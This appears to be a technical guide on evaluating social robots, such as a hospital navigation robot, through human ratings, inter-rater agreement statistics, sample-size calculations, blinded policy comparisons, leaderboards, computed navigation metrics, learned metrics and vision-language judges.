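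The risk is greatest when a label depends on guessing someone's state of mind. In one SHREC example, the observer decided that a participant was bored partly because she wandered around the room. The observer was probably right, since she had just said that she knew the topic, but some people concentrate better when they move. An autistic visitor may look away from the robot while listening closely. Someone who pauses for a long time before answering may be confused, being polite, or speaking a second language.

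The hospital should recruit observers whose backgrounds resemble those of its visitors, including neurodivergent observers, and ask them to write down what they saw before they interpret it. "She looked at the floor for six seconds" is still useful if "she lost interest" turns out to be wrong. The hospital should also keep minority labels, because a majority vote could discard the best-informed one. For example, two observers might think a visitor's flat "ok" shows disappointment, while a third, who shares the visitor's background, hears ordinary politeness.

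### When the participant's account should prevail

The participant should have the final say on what she felt or meant. If an observer marks a joke as offensive but the visitor says she enjoyed it, the hospital should not count her as offended. Her account should also stand when she reports a problem that the observer missed. A person whose foot the robot drove onto, for example, felt something that observers could hardly see.

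The recording is better evidence of what the robot did than a visitor's memory. A visitor may remember the robot interrupting her when the audio shows that she had stopped speaking two seconds earlier. The observer should correct her account of what happened but keep her complaint, because she may have meant to go on.

Whether the behaviour was acceptable is a separate question, which must sometimes be settled by the hospital's rules. Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues argue that users' ratings matter more than experts' because they probably predict whether people will come back. That makes sense for entertainment, but the reception robot makes a serious error if it announces a patient's cancer appointment to a full waiting room, even if the patient says he didn't mind.

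Participants' accounts can also be unreliable, because people forget details and a patient may be reluctant to criticise a robot in front of the staff who look after him. The hospital should have someone who doesn't work on the ward interview participants soon after the interaction and play them the clip without revealing the observer's label. If a person can't give an account, perhaps because of dementia, a relative or carer may be able to explain a gesture, but the form should record who gave the explanation.

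The data should keep both the observers' labels and the visitors' own. If observers mark 40 visitors as having lost interest and 25 of those visitors say they were listening, the observers' guideline for recognising lost interest is unreliable. The hospital should then rewrite the guideline and have observers recheck the other segments they labelled with it.

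## Measuring agreement and deciding how many ratings are enough

People who judge the same robot often disagree, whether they are reviewing a recording, labelling a conversation or rating an encounter they have just had. The hospital needs to know how much its judges disagree before it trusts their totals. It also needs enough ratings to tell whether a difference between two policies is real or due to chance.

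### What 85% agreement can hide

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, separately judge the same 200 recorded events:

| | B: acceptable | B: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: acceptable | 150 | 12 | 162 |
| A: unacceptable | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

They gave the same verdict on 170 events, so their percent agreement is 85%. But A calls 81% of events acceptable and B calls 84%. If they chose verdicts at random at those rates, without watching the recordings, they would still be expected to match on 0.81 × 0.84 + 0.19 × 0.16 = 71% of events.

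Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical comparison of such measures, gives the formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711), or about 0.48. The reviewers' agreement was about halfway between the level expected by chance and perfect agreement.

Neither number measures how well they agree about failures. To measure that, the hospital can double the number of events both called unacceptable and divide by the total number of "unacceptable" verdicts, which gives 2 × 20 / (38 + 32) = 57%. When one of them calls an event unacceptable, the other does so only 57% of the time. For acceptable events the figure is 91%. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that when the condition of interest is rare, the overall percentage mostly reflects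 agreement on ordinary cases. In its example, two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of babies' heartbeats and also agree on 85%. But they agree on 6 abnormal recordings and disagree on only 3, so their agreement on the abnormal class is 80%.

The 57% matters most for safety because the hospital is trying to count failures. It would report 20 failures if it required both reviewers to agree, 32 if it had hired only B, 38 if it had hired only A, and 50 if one vote were enough. The reported failure rate for these events could therefore range from 10% to 25%, depending on who reviews them and how their votes are combined. The 57% is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 43% to 70%, because it depends only on the 50 events that at least one reviewer marked unacceptable.

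Kappa has many critics. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* shows that kappa can be low despite high agreement when most cases belong to one class, and finds that this starts to happen once that class exceeds about 60% of cases. *An information-oriented paradigm in evaluating accuracy and agreement in radiology* gives an extreme example with two pairs of readers and 20,000 diagnoses per pair. One pair agrees on 73.4% of diagnoses and the other on 99.4%, yet both have a kappa of 0.5. The second pair agrees on the rare class only about 50% of the time, so its low kappa is a fair warning for safety work, although the paper treats the identical kappas as a flaw in the measure.

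*High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that another coefficient, AC1, stays close to the observed agreement. AC1 is 0.79 for the hospital's two reviewers and 0.99 for the radiology pair. Such high values would reassure a safety team that should be worried. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* repeats the criticism that kappa, by contrast, tends to underestimate agreement on the rare class, as it does here (0.48 against 57%). The hospital should publish the four counts in the table alongside its preferred coefficient, so that readers can calculate the others. It shouldn't rank its reviewers against SHREC's observers, whose kappa was 0.76, because kappa depends on the mix of events as well as on the people rating them.

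### Choosing a coefficient

| Measure | Suitable data | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any categories | Ignores matches due to chance |
| Agreement on one class | Two categories, one of them rare | Doesn't correct for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories | Depends on how common each category is |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered levels such as severity | Depends on the weights someone chose |
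| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, missing ratings, ordered or unordered answers | Also depends on how common each category is |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical ratings | Has several versions with different results |

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally. If one reviewer gives an event severity 1, a second reviewer's 2 counts as much disagreement as a 4. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps more weight, usually by squaring them, so a gap of one level has weight 1 and a gap of three levels has weight 9. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. Squared weights still give a confusion between levels 0 and 1 the same weight as one between levels 3 and 4, although on the hospital's scale a bruise is level 3 and a broken hip or a death is level 4. The hospital can set its own weights, but it should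 do so before seeing the ratings.

Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 minus a ratio, which is the disagreement among ratings of the same event divided by the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled all the ratings among the events. For the 200 events, alpha is 0.48, the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful when five observers share the clips and nobody watches all of them, because it can use incomplete data. As with weighted kappa, the analyst has to choose how to measure the distance between two answers.

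The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between encounters. Suppose one observer gives four encounters 2, 3, 4 and 5, while another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. They rank the encounters identically, so the "consistency" version of the coefficient is 1. The "absolute agreement" version is 0.77, because one observer is always a point harsher. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating the different versions and comparing them, since a consistency value above the absolute one reveals that some observers rate systematically higher than others. If the hospital has a pass mark, such as an average of 3.5, it needs absolute agreement, because a harsh observer could fail a robot that a lenient one would pass.

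Researchers also choose whether to report the reliability of one rater or of an average across several. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a collection of emotional speech recordings, reports 0.751 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of many. A hospital that plans to use one observer per clip can claim only single-rater reliability.

Labels such as "good" don't help much either. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* credits the researchers Koo and Li with a scale that labels 0.5 to 0.75 "moderate", while the Bangla paper credits them with one that labels 0.60 to 0.74 "good". The hospital should report the number, its confidence interval and which version of the statistic it used.

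### Careless raters and real dissent

A low coefficient doesn't show why raters disagree. Some may be tired or clicking at random, while others are attentive but have different ideas about how a robot should behave. More training might help the careless raters, but the attentive raters' disagreement gives the hospital information about what its visitors expect.

Repeated control items help to distinguish the causes of disagreement. The hospital shows each rater some clips twice, several days apart and mixed in with new ones, and checks whether the answers match. If a rater keeps contradicting herself, she is probably not paying attention, or the video is too poor to judge. If two raters are each consistent but disagree with each other, they probably have different standards, or the written rules are unclear.

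A few repeats are not enough to distinguish careful raters from careless ones fairly. Suppose a careful rater, judging the same cases twice as acceptable or unacceptable, gives the same verdict 90% of the time, while a careless one picks at random and matches 50% of the time. With ten repeats and a pass mark of seven, about 1% of careful raters would fail and 17% of careless ones would pass. With 20 repeats and a pass mark of 15, about 1% of careful raters would still fail, but only 2% of careless ones would pass. For numerical ratings, the hospital can calculate an intraclass correlation between the two rounds. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, note that researchers have not agreed on the best version for this purpose, so the report should name the formula used.

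A rater who answers "acceptable" to everything would pass this test, so the control items should also include clips with an obvious answer, such as one in which the robot rams a meal trolley.

The hospital should never exclude raters just because their ratings are far from everyone else's. Suppose ten people watch a robot squeeze past a wheelchair. Seven give it a 4, and three, who use wheelchairs themselves, give it a 1, so the average is 3.1. A rule that drops anyone more than two points from the median would remove the three wheelchair users. The average would rise to 4 and agreement would become perfect, even though the robot's behaviour hasn't changed. The hospital should write its exclusion rule before anyone sees the results, apply it using only the control items, and publish the results with and without the excluded raters.

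A study should report how the ratings were spread as well as their average, because an average of 3 could come from 20 people who all gave a 3, or from ten who gave a 1 and ten who gave a 5. The standard deviation shows the difference (0 in the first case and 2 in the second), but a count of how many people gave each rating is easier to understand.

### How many ratings a comparison needs

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether participants prefer a new policy to the old one on a five-point scale. It must decide the smallest difference worth detecting, say 0.5 points, and use a pilot to estimate the standard deviation of the ratings, say 1.1. If each rating comes from a different person, the usual formula for the number needed per policy is:

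n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is 2 × 7.84 × 1.21 / 0.25, or about 76 ratings per policy. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many ratings.

Researchers often ask each participant for several ratings instead, but ratings from one person tend to resemble each other. Some people are generous to every robot. If each person gives m ratings and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by the design effect:

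1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 10 ratings per person and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The hospital then needs 76 × 3.7, or about 281 ratings per policy, from about 29 people. An analyst who treated 76 ratings from eight people as independent would be far too confident in the result. Collecting more ratings from each person helps only up to a point, because even with thousands of ratings each, the hospital would still need about 23 people per policy.

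It can save effort by having the same people rate both policies, since a generous person is generous to both. These are the totals for the two policies together under the same assumptions:

| Design | People | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Different people for each policy, one rating each | 152 | 152 |
| Different people for each policy, ten ratings each | 58 | 580 |
| Same people, one rating of each policy | 54 | 108 |
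| Same people, ten ratings of each policy | 6 | 120 |

The last row is misleading because its calculation assumes that people differ only in how generously they rate, and that everyone would prefer the same policy by the same amount. A nurse in a hurry may like a fast robot that an elderly patient hates. Six people can't show how common each reaction is, and neither can the three in Pirk and colleagues' test of reliability between raters. The 54-person design is a better choice if the hospital randomises which policy each person meets first.

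### Scales, sliders and side-by-side choices

A five-point scale is quick and familiar, and its ratings are absolute, so a 1 is bad even if every other robot is worse. But it is coarse, and people use it differently. A slider from 0 to 100 allows finer distinctions, although few people could explain why they gave 74 instead of 71. It is also impossible to tell whether someone chose the slider's starting value or never moved the handle. Hiding the handle until the person clicks on the line avoids this.

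In a side-by-side comparison, the participant meets both policies under the same conditions and says which was better. Participants don't have to decide what a 4 means, and any general tendency to rate generously affects both policies equally. Such choices can also pick up differences that scores miss. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators scored a robot arm's progress on a task from 0 to 100 and also chose between two policies. They regularly gave both policies the same score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently.

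A side-by-side choice also discards information, because a narrow preference counts the same as an overwhelming one. If people simply chose whichever policy they would have rated higher, the hospital's 0.5-point difference would produce a split of about 65% to 35%. Detecting that split would take about 85 people, whereas 54 would be enough if each person rated both policies. Side-by-side choices are therefore worthwhile only if people compare more accurately than they rate, which a pilot can test.

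The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into a ranking. It gives each policy an ability score θ and assumes that:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, A should win 73% of the time. If B's score is also 1 higher than C's, the model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. That prediction fails if A is good in corridors, B at doorways and C in lifts, because one number can't describe all three skills.

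Atreya and colleagues found this to be a problem with robot arms, because a very easy or very hard task is little help in telling which policy is better. Their version of the model sorts comparisons into hidden groups of tasks. It gives each group a difficulty and each policy a bonus or penalty on that group, then calculates the chance that policy A succeeds where policy B fails. Its ranking of the policies was closer to that of a more exhaustive test than the plain model's was.

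A robot can win side-by-side comparisons and still be unacceptable. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on four kinds of robot and estimated that one system, MolmoAct2, would score 58% to 77% against an average competitor in every category of task, with a tie counting as half a win. Yet MolmoAct2 completed only 6% to 13% of its tasks. A hospital that uses side-by-side choices should also ask whether each robot was acceptable and whether it touched anyone.

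The form should allow ties, and the analyst should say how the results count them. In 901 of Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons, a general-purpose AI model competed against a policy built for robots. The general-purpose model got further 394 times, the robot policy got further 265 times, and they tied 242 times. The general-purpose models' win rate is 60% if ties are excluded and 57% if each tie counts as half a win.

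### Blinded comparisons of robot arms

Researchers have applied much of this in large tests of robot arms. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from Toyota Research Institute, examines whether a policy learns a new task better if it has already trained on hundreds of others. It reports 1,800 real-world trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition.

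The team grouped the trials into bundles. For each bundle, an operator arranged the objects to match a reference picture laid over the live camera view, ran one policy, put everything back and ran the next. The order was random and the operator didn't know which policy was running. Changes in the afternoon light would therefore affect all the policies about equally, and an operator who wanted the new policy to win couldn't favour it.

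Blinded raters can still recognise a policy from the robot's behaviour. If the new hospital policy always makes the robot slow down at doors, staff will soon recognise it. The hospital should ask them at the end to guess which policy was which. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the hospital should rely less on their opinions and more on yes-or-no questions about what the robot did.

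Toyota's operators answered questions of this kind, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people then checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, including some from earlier rounds. They found discrepancies in 2.31% of the success verdicts and 6.25% of all answers. In a set of 50 trials, 2.31% is about one trial, so if one policy beats another by a single success, the difference may be due to a labelling mistake.

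The policies with broad training succeeded significantly more often on two of the five long, unfamiliar tasks, such as slicing an apple, and got significantly further through the task on four. Complete success was rare, so counting completed steps revealed differences that the success rate did not show.

If both policies succeed about half the time, 50 trials per policy give 80% power to detect a difference only if it is at least about 28 percentage points. With 20 trials per policy, the difference would have to be about 44 points. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, finds that papers typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition and give no confidence intervals.

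### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Real trials are slow, so researchers want to stop once the answer looks clear. With an ordinary test, this produces more false positives. An analyst who checks for significance at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first positive result, has about a 14% chance of finding a difference when none exists. Sequential tests allow repeated checks without raising that risk. The Toyota team used one for its success rates.

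Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a sequential test that also works with partial scores. It starts with an evidence score of 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies that score by:

1 + ξ × (new policy's result − old policy's result)

Results run from 0 to 1, and ξ controls how strongly each pair counts. The test adjusts ξ as it goes, using only earlier results. If ξ stayed at 0.5, the evidence would grow by half each time the new policy succeeded and the old one failed, and halve each time the reverse happened. The test declares the new policy better if the evidence reaches 20. Eight wins in a row would be enough, but with one loss it would take ten wins. If the new policy is no better, the evidence does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks.

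Snyder and colleagues applied several tests to 500 of Toyota's real trials, which covered five tasks. A sequential test called STEP, which uses only success or failure, would have needed 376 trials. Their own test, which uses partial scores, would have needed 286, and another existing test would have needed 260. On one task, fitting a bicycle's brake rotor, no test reached a decision within 50 trials per policy.

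If a hospital gives partial credit for the distance a robot covers before it gets stuck, a robot that pushes past patients may score higher than one that waits for them. It is safer to give credit for steps such as "slowed down before the doorway" and "left room for the walking frame". A serious contact should end the trial at once, even if the statistical analysis needs more data.

### Rankings from many sites

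Toyota controlled its conditions tightly, whereas Atreya and colleagues let RoboArena evaluators at seven institutions choose their own tasks and surroundings. All the evaluators used the same type of robot arm. A server assigned each evaluator two policies without revealing their names, and the evaluator ran them one after the other from closely matched starting positions. This produced 612 comparisons of seven policies.

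To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The ranking from the paired choices was closer to this full ranking than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. However, the comparison somewhat favors RoboArena because the full ranking used the same tasks and evaluators as the paired choices.

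The Bradley-Terry model always produces a complete ranking, even when the data can't support one. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed RoboArena's data with a sequential method that leaves policies unranked when the evidence is too weak. After 5,106 trials, the method could separate the two worst policies from the rest and from each other, but couldn't separate the top five. The Bradley-Terry version behind RoboArena's leaderboard ranked all seven, and the policies in second to fifth place changed order as the data grew from 2,450 trials to 5,106.

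In a smaller comparison of four policies, the leaderboard's method ranked PG-Diff first. Badithela and colleagues call this wrong because their method ranks another policy above it with 90% confidence. But their method uses average progress scores, while the leaderboard uses people's preferences. Evaluators sometimes prefer one of two policies with equal scores, so the two rankings could differ without either being wrong. The changes in order are harder to justify. If a leaderboard gives no error margins, a hospital shouldn't pay extra to get the second-ranked policy instead of the fifth.

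RoboColosseum extends the approach to 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories, between 17 September and 28 October 2026. Its evaluators also rate each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The main ranking uses these ratings and whether each policy succeeded, so that a policy isn't ranked lower for being given harder tasks. The ratings seem to reflect actual difficulty, since policies completed 30.7% of the tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10.

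Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. On two of the robots, the halves agreed on the order of about 85% of pairs. On a third, a low-cost arm, they agreed on 59%, where chance would give 50%. Nguyen and colleagues also report that about 1,123 comparisons were enough, on average, to put 90% of pairs in the same order as the final ranking, or 400 to 500 if the comparisons were concentrated on the pairs whose order was least certain. These figures measure how quickly the ranking settles, not whether it is right, because a sample will naturally match the full data more closely as it includes more of it.

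The researchers also compared this ranking of robot policies with one they made after training each policy on 100 demonstrations of each task. The two rankings had little in common. On one robot arm, the policy that came last of five without the extra training came first with it. The tasks and scoring also differed between the rankings, and five policies are too few to measure the relationship well. Still, a hospital that chooses a policy from a public ranking and trains it for its own wards should then run its own blinded comparison.

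## Scoring robot movement without new human ratings

A blinded comparison takes weeks, and the hospital's engineers may change the policy several times in that period. They would like a program to score each version's runs the same day. It could use a computed measure, which is a formula applied to the recorded positions of the robot and the people around it. Or it could use a learned metric, which is a model trained on human ratings to predict the rating of a new encounter. Either score is useful only if it agrees with the ratings people would have given.

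### What the usual formulas leave out

| Measure | Formula | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | Smallest robot-to-person distance in the run | Ignores speed, so creeping past someone at 50 cm counts the same as racing past |
| Time in personal space | Seconds with anyone inside the limit / seconds in the run | A longer trip lowers the share |
| Time to collision | Gap / closing speed | Has no value if the robot is on course to miss, however narrowly |
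| Social work | W_r + the sum of W_p,i over all people i | Grows with the length of the run and the number of people |
| Path efficiency | Straight-line distance to the goal / distance travelled | A robot that never moves aside gets a perfect 1 |

Social work is based on a model that treats pedestrians as if forces pushed them away from each other and from obstacles. W_r adds up the sizes of the forces on the robot over the run, and W_p,i adds up the forces that the robot exerts on person i. A robot that waits 20 seconds to let a patient cross keeps adding social work while it waits. Dividing by the length of the run helps, but walls still add to the total in a narrow corridor where the robot meets nobody.

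A robot driving at 0.9 m/s straight at a patient standing 1.8 m away has a time to collision of 2 seconds. If it overtakes her with 20 cm to spare, no time to collision is defined, because the formula assumes that both will keep their current speed and direction, and on those paths they never meet. Yet she may find the second encounter more frightening, and a single step sideways into the robot's path would cause a collision.

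Researchers also draw the limits of personal space differently. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) sets the limit at 0.45 m, while other studies count intrusions at up to 0.8 m. A robot that passes a visitor at 0.5 m intrudes under a 0.8 m limit but not under a 0.45 m limit.

Averages can leave out the worst runs. Soualhi and colleagues simulated a corridor in which one policy collided with someone in 23% of runs. They calculated its average minimum distance, 0.67 m, only from runs in which the robot reached its goal. That figure alone would make the policy look safe, though they report collisions separately and argue that failed runs would distort the other figures.

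*Bi3* (2026), a dataset of people and robots sharing space, notes that high path efficiency can be a bad sign because the robot may not be adjusting its path for anyone. Scores for one part of the software can also mislead. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) tested robots with better and worse predictions of where people would walk. Better predictions did not make people more productive and had no significant relationship with how uncomfortable they found the robot.

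### Matching eleven measures to a survey

In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) tested whether computed measures could replace people's opinions. They recorded a real robot among people in a 4-by-5-metre laboratory area. The eight scenarios included overtaking, a blind turn and a "curious" person who kept blocking the robot. They ran each scenario three times with different controller settings, for a total of 24 runs.

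Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France then watched top-down animations of the runs. They rated the robot from 1 to 5 on unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and how early it acted to avoid people. Their ratings differed significantly between the three runs in every scenario, so they could tell the robot's behaviours apart.

The eleven computed measures were time to goal, path length, total turning, average speed, social work, social work per second, average distance to the nearest person, and the share of time spent in each of four distance zones. Trepella and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the 24 runs into two groups, once by their human ratings and once by the computed measures. They compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for groupings that match only by chance.

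With all eleven measures, the index was −0.04, no better than chance. The researchers then tried all 2,047 possible combinations of the measures. The best combination reached 0.54 and used average speed, social work per second, average distance to the nearest person, and time in the two closest zones.

They also compared single measures with the ratings. Distance to the nearest person, time in some of the zones, time to goal and speed were most strongly related to them. Social work was too noisy to be reliable. No measure captured smoothness well, not even total turning, which the researchers had expected to reflect it.

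The −0.04 may partly result from how they prepared the data. They scaled the computed measures within each scenario, but not the human ratings, so the best of the three runs got a 1 even if people disliked all three. The survey used top-down animations, which show little except distance, speed and direction, so it isn't surprising that distance and speed matched the ratings best. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that the animations can't convey what it is like to share a room with the robot.

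### How easily 2,047 tries can find a match

If the two groups are about equal in size, an index of 0.54 means that 21 of the 24 runs fell into matching groups, and 0.42 means that 20 did. If the computed measures had nothing to do with people's opinions and each combination sorted the runs by coin toss, about one combination in 650 would match on at least 20 runs. Among 2,047 combinations, that is about three on average. Trepella and colleagues' list of the four best combinations contains three at that level, with indices of 0.54, 0.42 and 0.42.

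This calculation is rough, because clustering isn't random like coin tosses and the combinations share many of the same measures. It suggests that chance could easily have produced the 0.54, though it doesn't show that it did. It is plausible that people prefer a robot that keeps its distance, but the single-measure results came from the same 24 runs, so they can't confirm the winning combination.

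An analyst could check such a result by repeating the whole search on a thousand random shuffles of the human ratings among the runs and counting how often the best combination reaches 0.54. Another check is to choose the combination using some scenarios and test it on the others. The paper reports neither check. It does, however, recommend the chosen measures only for preliminary screening, with human surveys kept as the "gold standard" for final validation.

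### SN26, a metric learned from ratings

In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to combine the measures. They trained their metric, revised in 2026 and called SN26, on 4,402 rated robot trajectories. Only 182 of the 4,427 trajectories they first collected were real. Most came from simulators, partly because it would be unethical to record a robot driving dangerously at real people.

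Raters watched each trajectory from above, read a sentence about the robot's task, and scored the movement on a slider from 0 ("extremely bad") to 1 ("extremely good"), with 0.5 meaning fair. One task was delivering fragile objects in a hospital and another was looking for a fire extinguisher during a fire. The same movement could therefore get different scores for different tasks.

A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turned each task description into ten numbers, such as the task's urgency, its risk, and how far the robot should stay from people. The network received these numbers along with the robot's movement and many of the usual computed measures. It is recurrent, so it reads the run one step at a time and updates an internal summary at each step. It then turns the final summary into a score from 0 to 1.

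The researchers tested SN26 on 211 trajectories that it hadn't trained on. These are some of the correlations with the human scores:

| Score | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SN26 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Most people within 0.4 m at once | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Share of time with someone within 0.4 m | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Minimum distance to people | 0.01 | 0.40 |
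| Path efficiency | 0.11 | 0.05 |

(A minus sign means that higher values went with worse human scores.)

An ordinary correlation measures how closely two scores follow a straight line, while a rank correlation compares only their order. The two probably differ so much for minimum distance because an extra 20 cm matters a lot when the robot is passing close to someone and hardly at all when it is across the room.

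SN26 accounts for about 64% of the variation in human scores (0.80 squared), compared with about 17% for the best single measure. But SN26 combines many inputs, so a simple weighted sum of the computed measures, fitted to the same ratings, would have been a stronger baseline. When the researchers removed groups of inputs and retrained the network, accuracy fell most without the inputs for collisions or intrusions into people's space. Removing any one group of task inputs made little difference.

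The task still changes SN26's scores in sensible ways. In the researchers' simulated examples, SN26 gave a score of almost zero to a robot moving at 0.2 m/s while looking for a fire extinguisher. It penalised high speed more when the robot was carrying samples of a deadly virus.

SN26's average error was 0.16 on the slider, or 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The hospital wanted to detect a difference of 0.5 points between policies, and a single SN26 score isn't precise enough to detect that. Averaging over many runs cancels out random errors, but it doesn't correct a tendency to overrate one policy.

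The researchers kept 22 of their 49 raters. They used repeated clips to check whether each rater was consistent, and a form of kappa to check whether each agreed with the average opinion. The second check may have removed careful raters with different needs, like the wheelchair users in the earlier example. It also makes the test easier, because the 0.80 measures agreement only with raters who passed. The researchers split the training and test data by trajectory, not by rater, so the result doesn't show how well SN26 predicts the opinions of new people.

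The training data cover only robots going to a given place in indoor areas with sides of 6 to 10 metres, not tasks such as guiding or following a person. The only objects are chairs, shelves, tables, lights and plants. The data therefore include none of a hospital's long corridors, beds on wheels or people with drip stands, and writing "hospital" in the task description doesn't change that.

Including many dangerous runs also raises the correlation, because a robot that hits someone is easy to tell from one that doesn't. The hospital's policies will mostly be fairly polite. If the predictable differences between its runs were half as large as those in the test data and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.80 to about 0.55.

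### Predicting a rating from movement and faces

The raters for SN26 were observers. *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023) tried to predict participants' ratings instead. Sixty people wore virtual-reality headsets and followed a robot through a simulated warehouse. The robot usually led them towards the destination, but sometimes it spun on the spot or went the wrong way for 20 seconds. During repeated pauses in the simulation, participants rated how competent, surprising and clear the robot had been on five-point scales.

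They then asked 100 other people to guess the participants' ratings from eight-second clips. Some saw an animated copy of the participant's face, some saw a moving diagram, and others saw both. The diagram showed where everyone was, where the participant was looking, the obstacles and the robot's goal. These are the average errors for competence, in points:

| Information | Human guesses | Best model | Random guesses |
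|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1.74 | 1.43 | 1.73 |
| Movement | 1.03 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Movement and face | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.81 |

People who saw only the face did no better than chance. The animation may have hidden subtle expressions, but cameras in a corridor would often miss the face altogether. The best model, a random forest of 100 decision trees, predicted the exact competence rating 52% of the time when it had the movement data.

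It was easier to predict whether a rating was low than to predict the exact number. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on participants left out of training, the average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.25 with five possible answers to 0.62 with two. Much of that rise comes from the easier task, because random guessing would score about 0.2 with five equally common answers and 0.5 with two.

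Zhang and colleagues looked at the clips where people's guesses were much better than the model's. In 68% of them, the robot had switched between behaviours or someone had reacted unusually, for example by getting in its way. The model did better when the robot followed one main pattern. A hospital that relied on such a model would therefore get its least reliable scores for edge cases, the encounters that most need attention.

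The researchers also tried the method on a real robot at Yale University, where 45 passers-by agreed to follow it. A model trained on these people's data had an F1 score of 0.61 for detecting low competence, and one trained only on virtual-reality data had 0.56. The scores varied greatly from person to person, partly because each person gave only about five ratings. The robot's faults were also obvious, such as leading people the wrong way, so the results don't show that the model would detect subtler ones, such as standing slightly too close.

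### Vision-language models as judges

An engineer could show a recording to a general-purpose vision-language model and ask whether the robot behaved well, without collecting ratings to train the model. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* says that these models can take several seconds to answer. That delay is too long for steering a robot, but it doesn't matter when scoring recordings overnight.

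The model must first identify what happened. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,968 questions about 60 real scenes, such as where people were, how they moved and whether they were interacting with the robot. At least five people answered the questions for each scene, and the models received the same images, including a view from above with numbered markers for pedestrians. Every model did worse than both the human consensus and a simple rule-based program.

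The comparison with the consensus means little because no model could beat it. The main measure is the share of human answers that a model matches, and the consensus is the most common human answer to each question. It is more worrying that the models scored below the fixed rules. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which are now old, so newer ones may do better.

*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) reports a more promising result. Experts drew three or four possible paths on each image, and 54 people chose the one they would take. The researchers asked a vision-language model the same question 12 times per image. In most scenes, its two most frequent choices matched the paths that people mainly chose. But this is fairly easy to achieve by chance, because two random picks would include the most popular path in half of the scenes with four options and two-thirds of those with three.

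Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't show that its answer is right. In *Robusto-2* (2026), which covers driving scenes in Lima and New York, each model's 20 answers to a question were very similar but differed markedly from people's. Some qualities may also be harder for models to judge than others. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) found that language models' ratings of conversations were valid for engagement but not for strangeness.

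### Policies trained to raise the score

Engineers can use a score to train a policy as well as to test it. Soualhi and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for moving out of the space close to people and penalised them for moving into it. In the corridor, one policy's average minimum distance from people rose from 0.16 m to 0.67 m, and the share of time it spent within 0.45 m of them fell from 10.9% to 5.5%. The motion also became slightly smoother, although the reward didn't include smoothness.

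The reward and the test both measured closeness to people, so most of this improvement shows only that training worked. Collisions fell much less, from 27% of runs to 23%, and the researchers left a study of human preferences for future work. When they gave the reward too much weight, the robot became overcautious, avoided gaps it could have used, and reached its goal less often. In a hospital, such a robot might score well on distance but deliver a patient's medicine late.

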